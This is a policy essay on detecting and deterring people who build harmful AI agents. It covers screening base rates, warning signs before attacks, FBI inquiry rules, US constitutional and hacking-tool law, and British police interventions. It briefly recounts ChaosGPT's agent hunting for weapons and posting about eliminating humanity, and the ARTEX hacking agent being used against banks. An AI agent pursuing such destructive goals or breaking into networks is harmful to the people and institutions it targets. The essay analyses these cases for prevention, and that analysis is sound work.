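Explosives ingredients are harder to control because many have everyday uses, for instance as fertiliser or hair bleach. A 2019 European Union regulation keeps the more concentrated forms of some chemicals from the general public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. In the United States such reports are mostly voluntary, but they have worked. In 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and a freight company separately alerted the local police. Agents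 found that Aldawsari had been collecting bomb materials and researching targets, and a court sentenced him to life in prison the following year.

Of these regimes, explosives reporting is the closest match for AI agents, since nearly all customers are harmless. The authorities rely on sellers to notice a strange quantity or a customer who can't explain what it is for, rather than monitoring everyone who buys fertiliser. But a person who only writes code buys nothing, so no seller can report them. An AI company could have a similar duty once someone runs the agent on its model. A code-sharing site would have much less to report, because everyone who downloads a tool gets the same file and nobody has to give a reason.

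Companies that make DNA to order check both the product and the customer. The customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens. If there is a match, staff ask who the customer is and why they want it. Hendrycks and colleagues use this as a model for AI companies' safeguards. But the screening is unreliable: when MIT researchers tested it with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

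Here too, the check comes when someone wants to turn the sequence into a physical substance, not when someone publishes it. Agent code never has to go through such a step. The nearest equivalent is perhaps when a user gives the agent a target. A company that hosts the model could then ask for proof that the target's owner has agreed to a test, which professional testers already have in their contracts. This would affect the people who ran ARTEX rather than the developer who wrote it, and only if they used a hosted model.

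## Can harmful intent be recognised in time?

An agency that wants to check on dangerous builders has to pick them out from a much larger number of harmless ones. This is hard because a method that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags as dangerous.

### Why a good screen mostly finds harmless people

Suppose a million people publish code for AI agents, and 50 of them intend serious harm. An agency writes a program that scans the code and whatever the builders have posted about it. The program flags 40 of the 50 dangerous people, or 80 per cent. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000 people. Of the roughly 10,040 people flagged, only about 1 in 250 is dangerous.

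The cause is the low base rate, meaning the share of the population that has the trait the agency is looking for. Here it is 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. Let b be the base rate, s the share of dangerous people the program flags, and f the share of harmless people it flags. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is then

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

When the share of people who are dangerous (b) is very small, the probability that a flagged person is dangerous is close to b multiplied by s/f, where s is the share of dangerous people who are flagged and f is the share of harmless people who are flagged. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.01, a flagged person is about 80 times as likely to be dangerous as someone picked at random. A flag is therefore strong evidence by most standards, but if 1 in 20,000 people is dangerous, only about 1 in 250 flagged people will be.

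Suppose the agency instead checks only people who openly declare a harmful aim. There are 2,000 of them, and 20 are dangerous, or 1 in 100. A declaration is therefore better evidence than a flag, but the agency misses the other 30 dangerous people, who have declared nothing.

| Whom the agency checks | People checked | Dangerous people among them | Rate | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
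| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 0 |
| People the program flags | About 10,040 | 40 | 1 in 251 | 10 |
| People who declare a harmful aim | 2,000 | 20 | 1 in 100 | 30 |

Under the earlier guesses about cost and harm, a check breaks even when the person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous. Checking everyone falls short of that threshold, while the other two policies easily exceed it. But these results depend on the guesses. If each check cost $50,000, including the burden on the person, the break-even chance would rise to 1 in 200 and the program would no longer break even. Even at the original cost, it would not break even if it wrongly flagged more than 8 per cent of harmless people instead of 1 per cent.

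If both policies pass, the agency still has to decide how many harmless people to bother. At $5,000 each, checking the people the program flags costs about $50 million and, if one check in ten works, stops four attackers. Checking the announcers costs $10 million and stops two. Using the program to stop two more attackers therefore takes another $40 million and about 8,000 more visits to harmless people. The break-even figure also assumes that a check is only a letter or a visit, and a 1 in 100 chance that might justify asking someone a question would hardly justify searching their house.

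### What lone attackers reveal

The example assumes that 40 per cent of dangerous people announce their aims. There is no good figure for people who build agents, and the closest evidence concerns terrorists and mass shooters who acted alone. Researchers call it "leakage" when such a person reveals an intention to harm.

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no uniform profile. But other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, extremist views or intention to use violence.

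*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 cases in more detail, mostly from the same data. Of these people, 86 per cent had told others about their extremist convictions. A third had expressed a wish to carry out an unspecified attack, and 26 per cent had revealed specific intentions. Most were careless, and only 6 per cent had taken steps to protect their data. However, the researchers chose most of the cases because a lot of information about them was available, which probably favours people who talked.

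The FBI's *Lone Offender* (2019) covers 52 attackers in the United States between 1972 and 2015. Good Morning America reports that bystanders had expressed concern about the attacker's behaviour in every case, and that in a quarter of cases somebody knew about the attacker's research, planning or preparation. All 52 were men, but according to HSToday, a security news site, the FBI found no other meaningful demographic pattern. UPI (2019) quotes John Wyman, whose FBI unit did the research, as saying that "there's no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding whether someone is a threat.

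*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2019. Seventy-nine of them (46.5 per cent) had told somebody that they intended harm, and 35 of those 79 had specifically mentioned a shooting.

These rates differ mainly because the studies count different things. For an officer who reads public posts, the most important figure is how many attackers revealed their intentions online, and only ten of the 170 shooters did. Many of the shootings happened before social media, but even if all ten were among the 101 shooters since 1999, the rate would be about 10 per cent. At that rate, the agency in the invented example would find five dangerous people among roughly 2,000 announcers, or 1 in 400, and miss the other 45.

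Attackers also tend to reveal the details of their plans in conversation. Among the people in Schuurman and colleagues' study who revealed specific intentions, 71 per cent did so offline. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* found in American court records that attackers inspired by Islamic State expressed general support in public and online, but told co-conspirators their real plans verbally.

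Hackers probably reveal less of their intent than lone terrorists do. Lone terrorists often want to publicise a cause, whereas someone who plans to rob a bank with an AI agent gains nothing by announcing it. Even among terrorists, those who keep quiet may be the worst. Schuurman and colleagues give the examples of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway, and Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber.

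Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had previously received counselling or been suicidal were more likely to reveal their plans, and they interpret many such statements as cries for help. They argue that if officials respond mainly with punishment, people will stop making these statements and the chance to intervene will disappear.

### How often harmless people say the same things

All of these studies start with attackers and look back at what they said. They can estimate the chance that an attacker talked beforehand, but an agency needs to know the chance that someone who talks will attack, which could be thousands of times smaller. Newer research has the same limitation. *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators*, which covers shootings up to 2024, includes only the 175 shooters who had clearly given some warning, so it has no comparison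 group of people who said similar things and did nothing.

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 members of an online panel and compared them with 125 lone-actor terrorists. Of the panel, 7.8 per cent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. Among the 706 members who answered the more sensitive questions directly, 12.8 per cent had expressed a desire to hurt others and 7.1 per cent had searched online for extremist materials. The terrorists were more likely to have expressed a desire to hurt others, dealt with extremists and had a stockpile of weapons, but no single factor easily separated the two groups.

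The survey result limits how much an agency can infer from such statements. If 12.8 per cent of harmless people have expressed a desire to hurt others, hearing someone do so would raise the odds that they are an attacker by a factor of only 1/0.128, or about 8, even if every attacker had done the same. In the invented example, that would raise the odds from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 2,600, still too low to justify a check.

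Publishing an agent with orders to destroy humanity, as ChaosGPT's creator did, should be stronger evidence of harmful intent than telling a friend that you would like to hit somebody, because far fewer people do it. But it helps an agency only to the extent that dangerous people do it more often than pranksters, and there is no survey on that.

To reduce false alarms, Schuurman and colleagues look for capability as well as intent. Checking for capability works best when the means of attack are unusual. In their cases, 71 per cent of the explosives were made for violence, but attackers had acquired only 47 per cent of the firearms for that purpose. The other firearms came from people who already owned them for hunting, sport or other crimes. Hacking agents are more like guns than bombs in this respect, because many people already have one for work and anyone else can download one quickly.

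The authorities may also spot a dangerous person without stopping them. In Schuurman and colleagues' study of involvement in terrorism, the authorities already suspected 27 per cent of the people while they were preparing their attacks. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* notes that the 18-year-old who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, had previously been referred three times to government prevention programmes. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had also come to the attention of the police and OpenAI.

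### Searching data for future attackers

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jonas and Harper argue against searching large databases for patterns that predict terrorism. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They accept that such searches work for credit card fraud, because companies can learn from thousands of known cases a year. Terrorist attacks are rare and differ from each other, so they provide no reliable pattern to learn. Very few people are terrorists, so if a test that is 99 per cent accurate were applied to a population of 300 million, almost all of the roughly 3 million people it flagged would be innocent.

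Their main example is a search that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, ran shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Asher looked for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including their ethnicity and religion. The search produced 1,200 names, including those of five hijackers.

Jonas and Harper treat this as a failure because over 99 per cent of the names were wrong, which seems too harsh. One in 240 is slightly better than the program's rate in the invented example, and the FBI would surely have questioned 1,200 people if that could have prevented the attacks. Their better objection is that Asher ran the search afterwards, when he knew who the attackers were and what they had done. A program run in August 2001 would not have had that knowledge. Even with it, Asher missed 14 of the 19 hijackers.

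Jonas and Harper prefer that investigators follow leads from known suspects. The US government already had information linking two of the 9/11 hijackers to al-Qaeda, and one of them was listed in the San Diego phone book. But in August 2001 the FBI assigned the search for the other to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. For AI agents, this approach would mean starting from an attack or a known criminal and tracing the tools and accounts involved, without reading the code of everyone who builds agents.

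Taipale (2007) responded to the paper in testimony to the US Senate, arguing that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that good technical design can protect privacy. Whether such tools work may depend on what they look for. Cyberattacks are more like fraud than terrorism because there are many examples to learn from. With thousands of ARTEX installations to study, a program could probably learn to recognise an agent's attack on a network. This would help defenders, but it would not reveal which builders mean harm, because a tool looks much the same whoever wrote it and whatever their reason.

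Police now use AI for a simpler task, sorting warnings from the public. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) describes software that transcribes calls to the FBI's tip line, compares them with other complaints, and scores each tip so that staff see the most threatening ones first. Patel, the FBI's director, credits the software with helping to stop a school shooting in North Carolina. If it did help, it was because somebody had called about the danger. Patel gave no figures for how often the scores are wrong.

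AI companies face the same trade-off when they read their customers' conversations. When OpenAI loosened its rules for contacting the police, it became less likely to miss a dangerous user and more likely to report a harmless one.

### What banks' reports yield

Banks have reported suspicious customers to the government for decades, so their record gives some idea of what a similar duty on AI companies would produce. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports. Of these, 636, or about one in 7,500, named people in the FBI's international terrorism investigations, 279 people in all. The reports cover every kind of financial crime, so this ratio is not a fair measure of the whole system.

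The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, found that only about 4 per cent of the 640,000 reports in its study of 2017 led to any follow-up by law enforcement. That is still higher than the 1 in 100 among people who declare a harmful aim in the invented example. A higher rate would be expected, because financial crime is much more common than planning a devastating attack, and a follow-up doesn't mean that the customer was guilty.

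Nobody knows how useful banks' reports of suspicious activity are. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track this, according to MeriTalk's account of a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Banks must also report large cash transactions, whether or not they seem suspicious. The GAO found that agencies had opened about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports from 2014 to 2023 in FinCEN's own system.

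Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that the bank-reporting system doesn't work. The title exaggerates the gap, because most of the 28.7 million are routine cash reports, and the 275 is an estimate for the tax agency's criminal investigators alone. But FinCEN's figures support the argument. Only 11.7 per cent of the cases those investigators opened in 2025 began with a bank's report, yet in 88.6 per cent a bank had filed at least one report linked to the main suspect. So the reports seem more useful for investigating known suspects than for finding new ones. Anthony concludes that agencies should get a warrant for bank records once they have a suspect.

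Banks also have good reason to report customers they are unsure about, since FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025.

### Harmless people with alarming agents

A person who reads a builder's stated goal carefully can still misjudge it, because several kinds of harmless people give agents alarming goals.

Some people who announce harmful plans are joking. During the 2023 argument about ChaosGPT, one person called for an alliance of "HeroGPTs" to find and destroy ChaosGPTs, and promised great honour in Valhalla to anyone who donated hardware. No reader would take the comment for a threat. But an agent built to this plan would find and disable other people's programs, and a description of it without the joke would read like a description of malware.

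Artists and game designers need villains. Another person in that discussion was trying to get ChatGPT to run long games of Dungeons & Dragons, and suggested having a second model manage the game's memory. If the game has an evil sorcerer, the agent's files will contain plans for conquest and murder. An artwork about a machine that wants to end humanity could look exactly like ChaosGPT.

Safety researchers give models harmful goals to see whether the models pursue them and how far they get. Anyone who read AISI's instructions for the Zero Energy test without knowing the company was simulated would have good reason to worry.

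Security testers' agents look much like criminals' agents, because the code doesn't show whether a client has given permission. Testers and safety researchers are also more likely than most people to have agents that work. A government that looked for capability as well as an alarming goal would therefore clear the pranksters and artists, but leave many of the researchers and testers under suspicion.

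People who intend harm have good reason to hide it. Ryuki Hayashi, for instance, never told the chatbots that he was making ransomware. ARTEX's developer described it as a tool for authorised testing, perhaps sincerely, but anyone who builds a hacking agent can say the same.

How a builder uses an agent is better evidence of intent than the agent's stated goal. An agent aimed at a real bank is hard to explain as art, and a call to the bank would settle whether it had agreed to a test. But this evidence may come very late. The lone attackers in Schuurman and colleagues' study typically began preparing months or even years in advance, while some of Storm-0940's break-ins took only hours. If a builder publishes a tool and lets strangers choose the targets, there may never be such evidence about the builder.

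## What the law already allows agencies to do

An FBI agent who saw the ChaosGPT video in April 2023 could have started looking into its maker that day, without evidence of a crime. American law places few limits on reading people's public posts or asking them questions, but much stricter limits on reading their private messages or punishing them for what they wrote.

### The FBI's three levels

The Justice Department's 2008 guidelines for FBI operations set out three levels of inquiry. The levels differ mainly in the factual predicate, the specific facts agents must have before they start.

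| Level | What agents need | What they may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose, such as preventing a federal crime, but no particular facts | Read public material, check government records, interview people, use informants, watch someone in public, and subpoena phone or email companies for a subscriber's details | None |
| Preliminary investigation | Any allegation or information indicating a possible crime or threat to national security | Anything lawful except wiretaps and searches that need a warrant | Six months, with extensions |
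| Full investigation | An "articulable factual basis" that reasonably indicates a crime or threat | Anything lawful | None |

Agents need only an assessment to read public posts or run an official check. The guidelines give the example of agents searching the internet for sites where people openly promote terrorist crimes. An assessment also allows some covert surveillance. Agents need no specific facts about a builder to follow that person in public or recruit a friend as an informant. They must open an investigation before using undercover operations or lie-detector tests.

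GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) counts about 127,000 assessments that the FBI opened and closed from 2018 through 2024, or roughly 18,000 a year. About 14 per cent of the main type, which looks into possible crimes and the people involved, became investigations. The rest may still have been worthwhile, since clearing someone is a useful result. But agents can also clear the wrong person. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported weaknesses in how the FBI had assessed some people who later committed terrorist attacks.

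The guidelines do not let agents collect information on Americans "solely for the purpose of monitoring" speech that the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" makes this a weak limit. An agent who opened a file on a programmer just for criticising AI companies would break the rule, but one who opened a file on ChaosGPT's user could say that the purpose was to prevent a crime. The person under investigation also can't enforce the guidelines in court, because they are internal, and senior FBI officials can approve exceptions.

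These rules seem to have stayed in place through 2025 and 2026. The latest version of the FBI's internal guide that GAO used is from January 2024, and the FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy repeats the rule that agents should use the least intrusive method feasible.

The department's priorities have changed more. In a December 2025 memo, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to charge every federal crime they came across in certain investigations, as far as the law permits. The FBI must also list groups whose acts may amount to domestic terrorism and update the list every 30 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Issues Sweeping New Domestic Terrorism Directive* (2025). The memo applies retroactively, so the firm expects agents to return to closed cases.

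Brzozowski (2025), in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules*, argues that the memo directs all this at one broad ideology, antifascism, and works around the guidelines without repealing them. Brzozowski, who spent ten years as the department's counsel for domestic terrorism, warns that a later administration could replace antifascism with another label. The memo is not about AI, but it suggests that an attorney general could use a memo to order agents to look for dangerous AI builders, since assessments need no factual predicate.

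### When words lose their protection

The First Amendment limits what the government can punish, but it doesn't stop an investigator from treating a public post as a clue. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that the government can punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the speaker is trying to cause "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected a demonstrator who had talked about taking the street "later", because this was at most a call to break the law at some indefinite time.

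ChaosGPT's tweet about eliminating human beings fell far short of incitement, because it set no time for doing so and none of the account's 19 followers was likely to act on it.

Threats have a different test. A true threat is a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which involved a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer, the Supreme Court added that the speaker must have been at least reckless, meaning he knew others might well take his words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. Courts also consider context. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man had told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was the president, and the Court called this political hyperbole. A plan to destroy humanity with a chatbot sounds even less serious, but a builder who named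 a real person as the target would be at much greater legal risk.

Typing a goal into an agent doesn't fit either test well, because the user is addressing software. Courts don't protect words that are themselves part of committing a crime, such as instructions to a hired killer. A command that sends an agent to break into a bank should be treated the same way.

### Publishing code and instructions

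The developer of ARTEX published code, and American courts have treated code as speech since the legal disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas and that officials had too much freedom to refuse a licence. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

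The First Amendment's protection of code is limited because code also does things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Such a law is constitutional if it serves a substantial government interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

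A register that programmers had to join before publishing an agent would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it resembles the licensing scheme that Bernstein challenged. A ban on distributing programs whose main function is to break into computers would be more likely to survive one. These rulings come from appeals courts, though, and the Supreme Court might rule differently.

In 1999 Congress made it a federal crime to teach people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute such information, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person knowing that they plan such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Someone who posts an explanation of explosives to help bombers breaks this law, even though a chemistry teacher can legally give the same explanation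 to a class.

The law on weapon-making instructions does not cover hacking tools. If Congress extended it to cover them, it would probably still not reach ARTEX's developer, because prosecutors would have to prove that the developer lied in claiming to want only authorised testing.

### Was ChaosGPT an attempted crime?

Some people wanted ChaosGPT's user prosecuted, and attempt is the obvious charge. It requires an intent to commit a particular crime and a "substantial step" towards committing it that is strong evidence of that intent. Congress has not passed a general law against attempts, so prosecutors would have needed a crime whose own statute also covers attempts, such as murder or the use of a weapon of mass destruction.

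Intent would have been hard to prove, since the video could easily have been a joke. The agent searched for destructive weapons, read about the Soviet Tsar Bomba, started a second agent and posted two tweets. Even if the user had done all this by hand and confessed to meaning every word, a court would almost certainly have called it preparation rather than an attempt. Reading about a bomb online falls well short of the acts that the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, lists as examples of what can count as a substantial step toward a crime. These include lying in wait for the victim, scouting the place and possessing materials specially designed for the crime.

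An attempt can be a crime even if the plan had no chance of success. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket is still guilty of attempted theft. In 2010 Mohamed Osman Mohamud tried to set off what he thought was a van bomb at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon. The bomb was a fake supplied by undercover FBI agents. A jury convicted him, and he received 30 years in prison.

The law on attempted crimes may make an exception for methods that no sensible person would expect to work, such as the textbook example of sticking pins in a doll. The Model Penal Code lets a judge reduce or dismiss the charge if neither the conduct nor the person is a danger to the public. Asking GPT-4 to destroy the world in 2023 might qualify. The lack of danger also rules out reckless endangerment, which generally requires a real danger to somebody, though one participant in the 2023 argument thought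 it would cover such projects.

Attempt law would apply much sooner to someone using ARTEX. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal computer crime law, covers attempts. A user who enters a real bank's address and starts the agent has probably taken a substantial step toward the crime before the agent finds a way in. Police who learn of the attack in time can use the law to intervene, but not against a builder who never chooses a target.

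Britain can act earlier in terrorism cases. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, it is a crime to do anything to prepare for a terrorist act with the intention of committing it or helping someone else commit it, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. A few searches might be enough if prosecutors could prove that intent. They would also have to show a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and it isn't obvious that "cause chaos and destruction" is one.

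### When agents need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search something in which people reasonably expect privacy. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. Police can read public posts without a warrant, because people can't reasonably expect those posts to be private. For instance, while ARTEX's page was up, an officer could have copied the public list of accounts that had starred it.

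Records that a company holds are more complicated. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a business, such as a bank or a phone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds some protection for electronic records, in three tiers:

- A subpoena, which needs no judge, gets a customer's name, address and payment details.
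- A court order gets other records about the account, such as logs of when the customer used it. Agents must give specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation.
- A warrant gets the contents of messages. The act itself allows less for some older messages, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email.

Congress wrote the act for email and remote file storage, and a chatbot fits neither category perfectly. But conversations with a chatbot and files on a rented server are often at least as private as email, so courts will probably require a warrant for them too.

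The third-party doctrine has been shrinking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get days or months of location records from a suspect's phone company. The Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a "geofence" warrant to make Google find phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google narrowed the results in several steps to three names, including Okello Chatrie's, and also gave police a record of his movements over about two hours.

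The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning on Google's location feature. The Court disagreed, 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that the feature was optional and that the data covered only a short time near a public place.

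Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) explains that police now need a valid warrant for such data, but that the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. The ruling will probably not help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant.

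*Chatrie* is about location data, but its reasoning could apply much more widely. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the ruling "casts serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information and might also affect warrants that require Google to identify who searched for particular terms. An agency looking for dangerous builders might want something similar, such as the name of every customer who asked a chatbot for help with ARTEX. That search would start from a tool and identify many people, most of them harmless. Nobody knows whether a court would approve it, since it is still unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all.

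Agents can therefore get an individual builder's name much more easily than the person's conversations. During an assessment, they can already subpoena an email company for the name behind an address. To read the person's chats, they likely need probable cause, which a strange video won't provide. The FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide* (2016) also forbids search warrants for some information in preliminary investigations, so agents may first need enough facts to open a full investigation. A company may volunteer the messages in an emergency, but the outcome then depends on the company's judgement, as it did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

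Foreigners abroad mostly can't invoke the Fourth Amendment. Someone in China who ran ARTEX against Korean banks has little legal protection from American surveillance, though distance protects them in practice.

### Laws against making and supplying tools

Some countries punish people for making or supplying hacking tools, which gives police a reason to look at builders before an attack happens. The main international agreement is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which about 80 countries have joined. Article 6 requires members to outlaw making, selling or distributing a program designed mainly for computer crime, if the person intends it to be used for such a crime. It exempts authorised testing. Countries can opt out of most of the article, and the United States did so for tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems.

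Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, is stricter. It criminalizes making or supplying a program with the intent that somebody use it for hacking, and supplying one while "believing that it is likely" that somebody will. The maximum sentence is two years.

Under the belief test, ARTEX's original developer is in a much stronger position than anyone who put the code back online in late November. In July 2026 the developer could plausibly have expected mostly professional testers to use it, whereas anyone who republished it had probably read about the banks, ConnectWise and the FBI's notice. If that person were in Britain, a prosecutor could argue that they believed criminal use was likely. The same argument would work against almost anyone who publishes a popular security tool, because criminals use all of them. Prosecutors therefore have official guidance to consider whether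 a tool is widely available and has a substantial legitimate use.

Germany has a similar law, which alarmed security companies when it passed in 2007. Two years later the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law covers only programs made for crime, not those merely suitable for it. On this reading, ARTEX's description as a testing tool would be a good defence unless prosecutors could show that it was false.

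The United States has no general offence of writing a hacking tool, so prosecutors have to connect the author to other people's crimes. They did this with Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer who used a hacking forum to sell NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and received 33 months in prison. The program had lawful uses, but Huddleston admitted that he had meant to help customers who wanted it for crime.

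China's criminal law punishes people who supply programs made specially for breaking into computers. In serious cases, it also punishes people who supply any program to someone they know is breaking into computers. If ARTEX's developer was in China, the law may help explain the denials in the farewell notice.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would also ban making, adapting, possessing or supplying AI image generators designed to produce child abuse images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. A ban on possession is easier to justify for these generators than for hacking agents. The generators' only legitimate users are people testing safeguards, and the government later proposed an exemption for authorised testers. A similar ban on hacking agents would have to exempt the whole security testing profession.

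### How far AI laws reach individuals

The most widely discussed AI laws hardly apply to people like ARTEX's developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times the estimated amount for GPT-4. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. It requires these companies to register, but someone who writes a harness for another company's model would not have to, because they don't train a model.

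China's rules come closer to a register of AI products. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to file details of their algorithms with the government if the service could influence public opinion. The rules exempt people who develop AI without offering it to the public in China, and they probably don't cover a harness with no model of its own. The European Union's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include hacking agents.

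The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would affect individuals much more. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the part aimed at large companies would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

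Another part of the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The traits include the ability to automate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can do both. Reckless violations would be crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

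Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* suggests that a harness could matter too, because the definition of superintelligence includes systems that somebody could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

Read literally, the bill would make it a crime to knowingly keep a capable open-weight model connected to ARTEX, even for a penetration tester with a signed contract. It would also let the FBI open a preliminary investigation without any sign of a harmful aim. That requires only information that indicates a possible crime, and a public post about running such an agent would provide it.

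The bill has not become law. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican votes. Such a narrow ban would presumably not affect most people who build hacking agents.

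## Do official warnings work, and whom can they reach?

An officer who may lawfully question a builder still needs reason to think the conversation will help. The earlier cost calculation assumed one dangerous person in ten would give up, or get caught, because of a visit. Nobody has tested that figure on people who build AI agents. The closest evidence comes from police efforts to steer young people away from hacking, and most of it concerns denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month. Many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

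### Letters and visits in Britain

Since at least 2014, British police have been warning people at risk of turning to illegal hacking. The National Crime Agency (NCA) coordinates the programme, now called Cyber Choices, and regional and local police deliver it. The NCA's *Cyber Choices* describes its aim as helping people use their skills legally.

The mildest measure is a "cease and desist" letter, a written request to stop, with a note about the risk of prosecution. During a visit, officers discuss their suspicions, explain the law and suggest legal uses for the same skills. Some people also attend a voluntary one-day workshop with security companies, and younger attendees must bring a parent or guardian.

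The police have often started from a list of customers. In 2014 they made 80 visits to buyers of Blackshades, a program for taking control of other people's computers. The next year they worked from the leaked user database of a booter called LizardStresser. They arrested six people who had bought attacks and visited about 50 others who had registered, which was not a crime (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, *Booting the Booters*, 2019).

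For *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023) invited 182 people who had received a police letter, visit or workshop to describe their behaviour before and after it. Only 23 answered. They rated how often they had done each of 14 harmful things online, from 0 for never to 4 for daily, and their average total fell from 6.9 before to about 0.6 afterwards. Of the 20 who answered for the later period, 14 reported no offences. Workshops did no better than letters and visits.

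The police probably didn't cause the whole fall. People who were still attacking websites had little reason to answer a letter that the NCA had forwarded. Six respondents had stopped for other reasons, mostly because they grew up, and one of them complained that the police had turned up years later. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people whom the police hadn't contacted. Bada and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend a randomised trial, which would assign people at random to different kinds of contact.

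The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) uses police records to follow a much larger group, 1,041 people referred between December 2017 and April 2025. After their referral, six (0.58 per cent) committed a proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act, and 144 (13.8 per cent) committed a proven offence of any kind. The agency compares the 0.58 per cent figure with a survey in which 1.14 per cent of British teenagers reported persistent hacking, and concludes that its participants offended at about half that rate.

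This conclusion is shaky. With only six cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, which includes the survey figure. The survey also counted hacking that teenagers admitted, while police records include only proven offences, and hackers often aren't caught. For crime in general, the NCA uses national reoffending rates of 26 to 33 per cent as its comparison. Those rates are for people who already had a conviction or caution, whereas the programme also takes people who have not been charged. The NCA does not claim that the programme caused the low rates.

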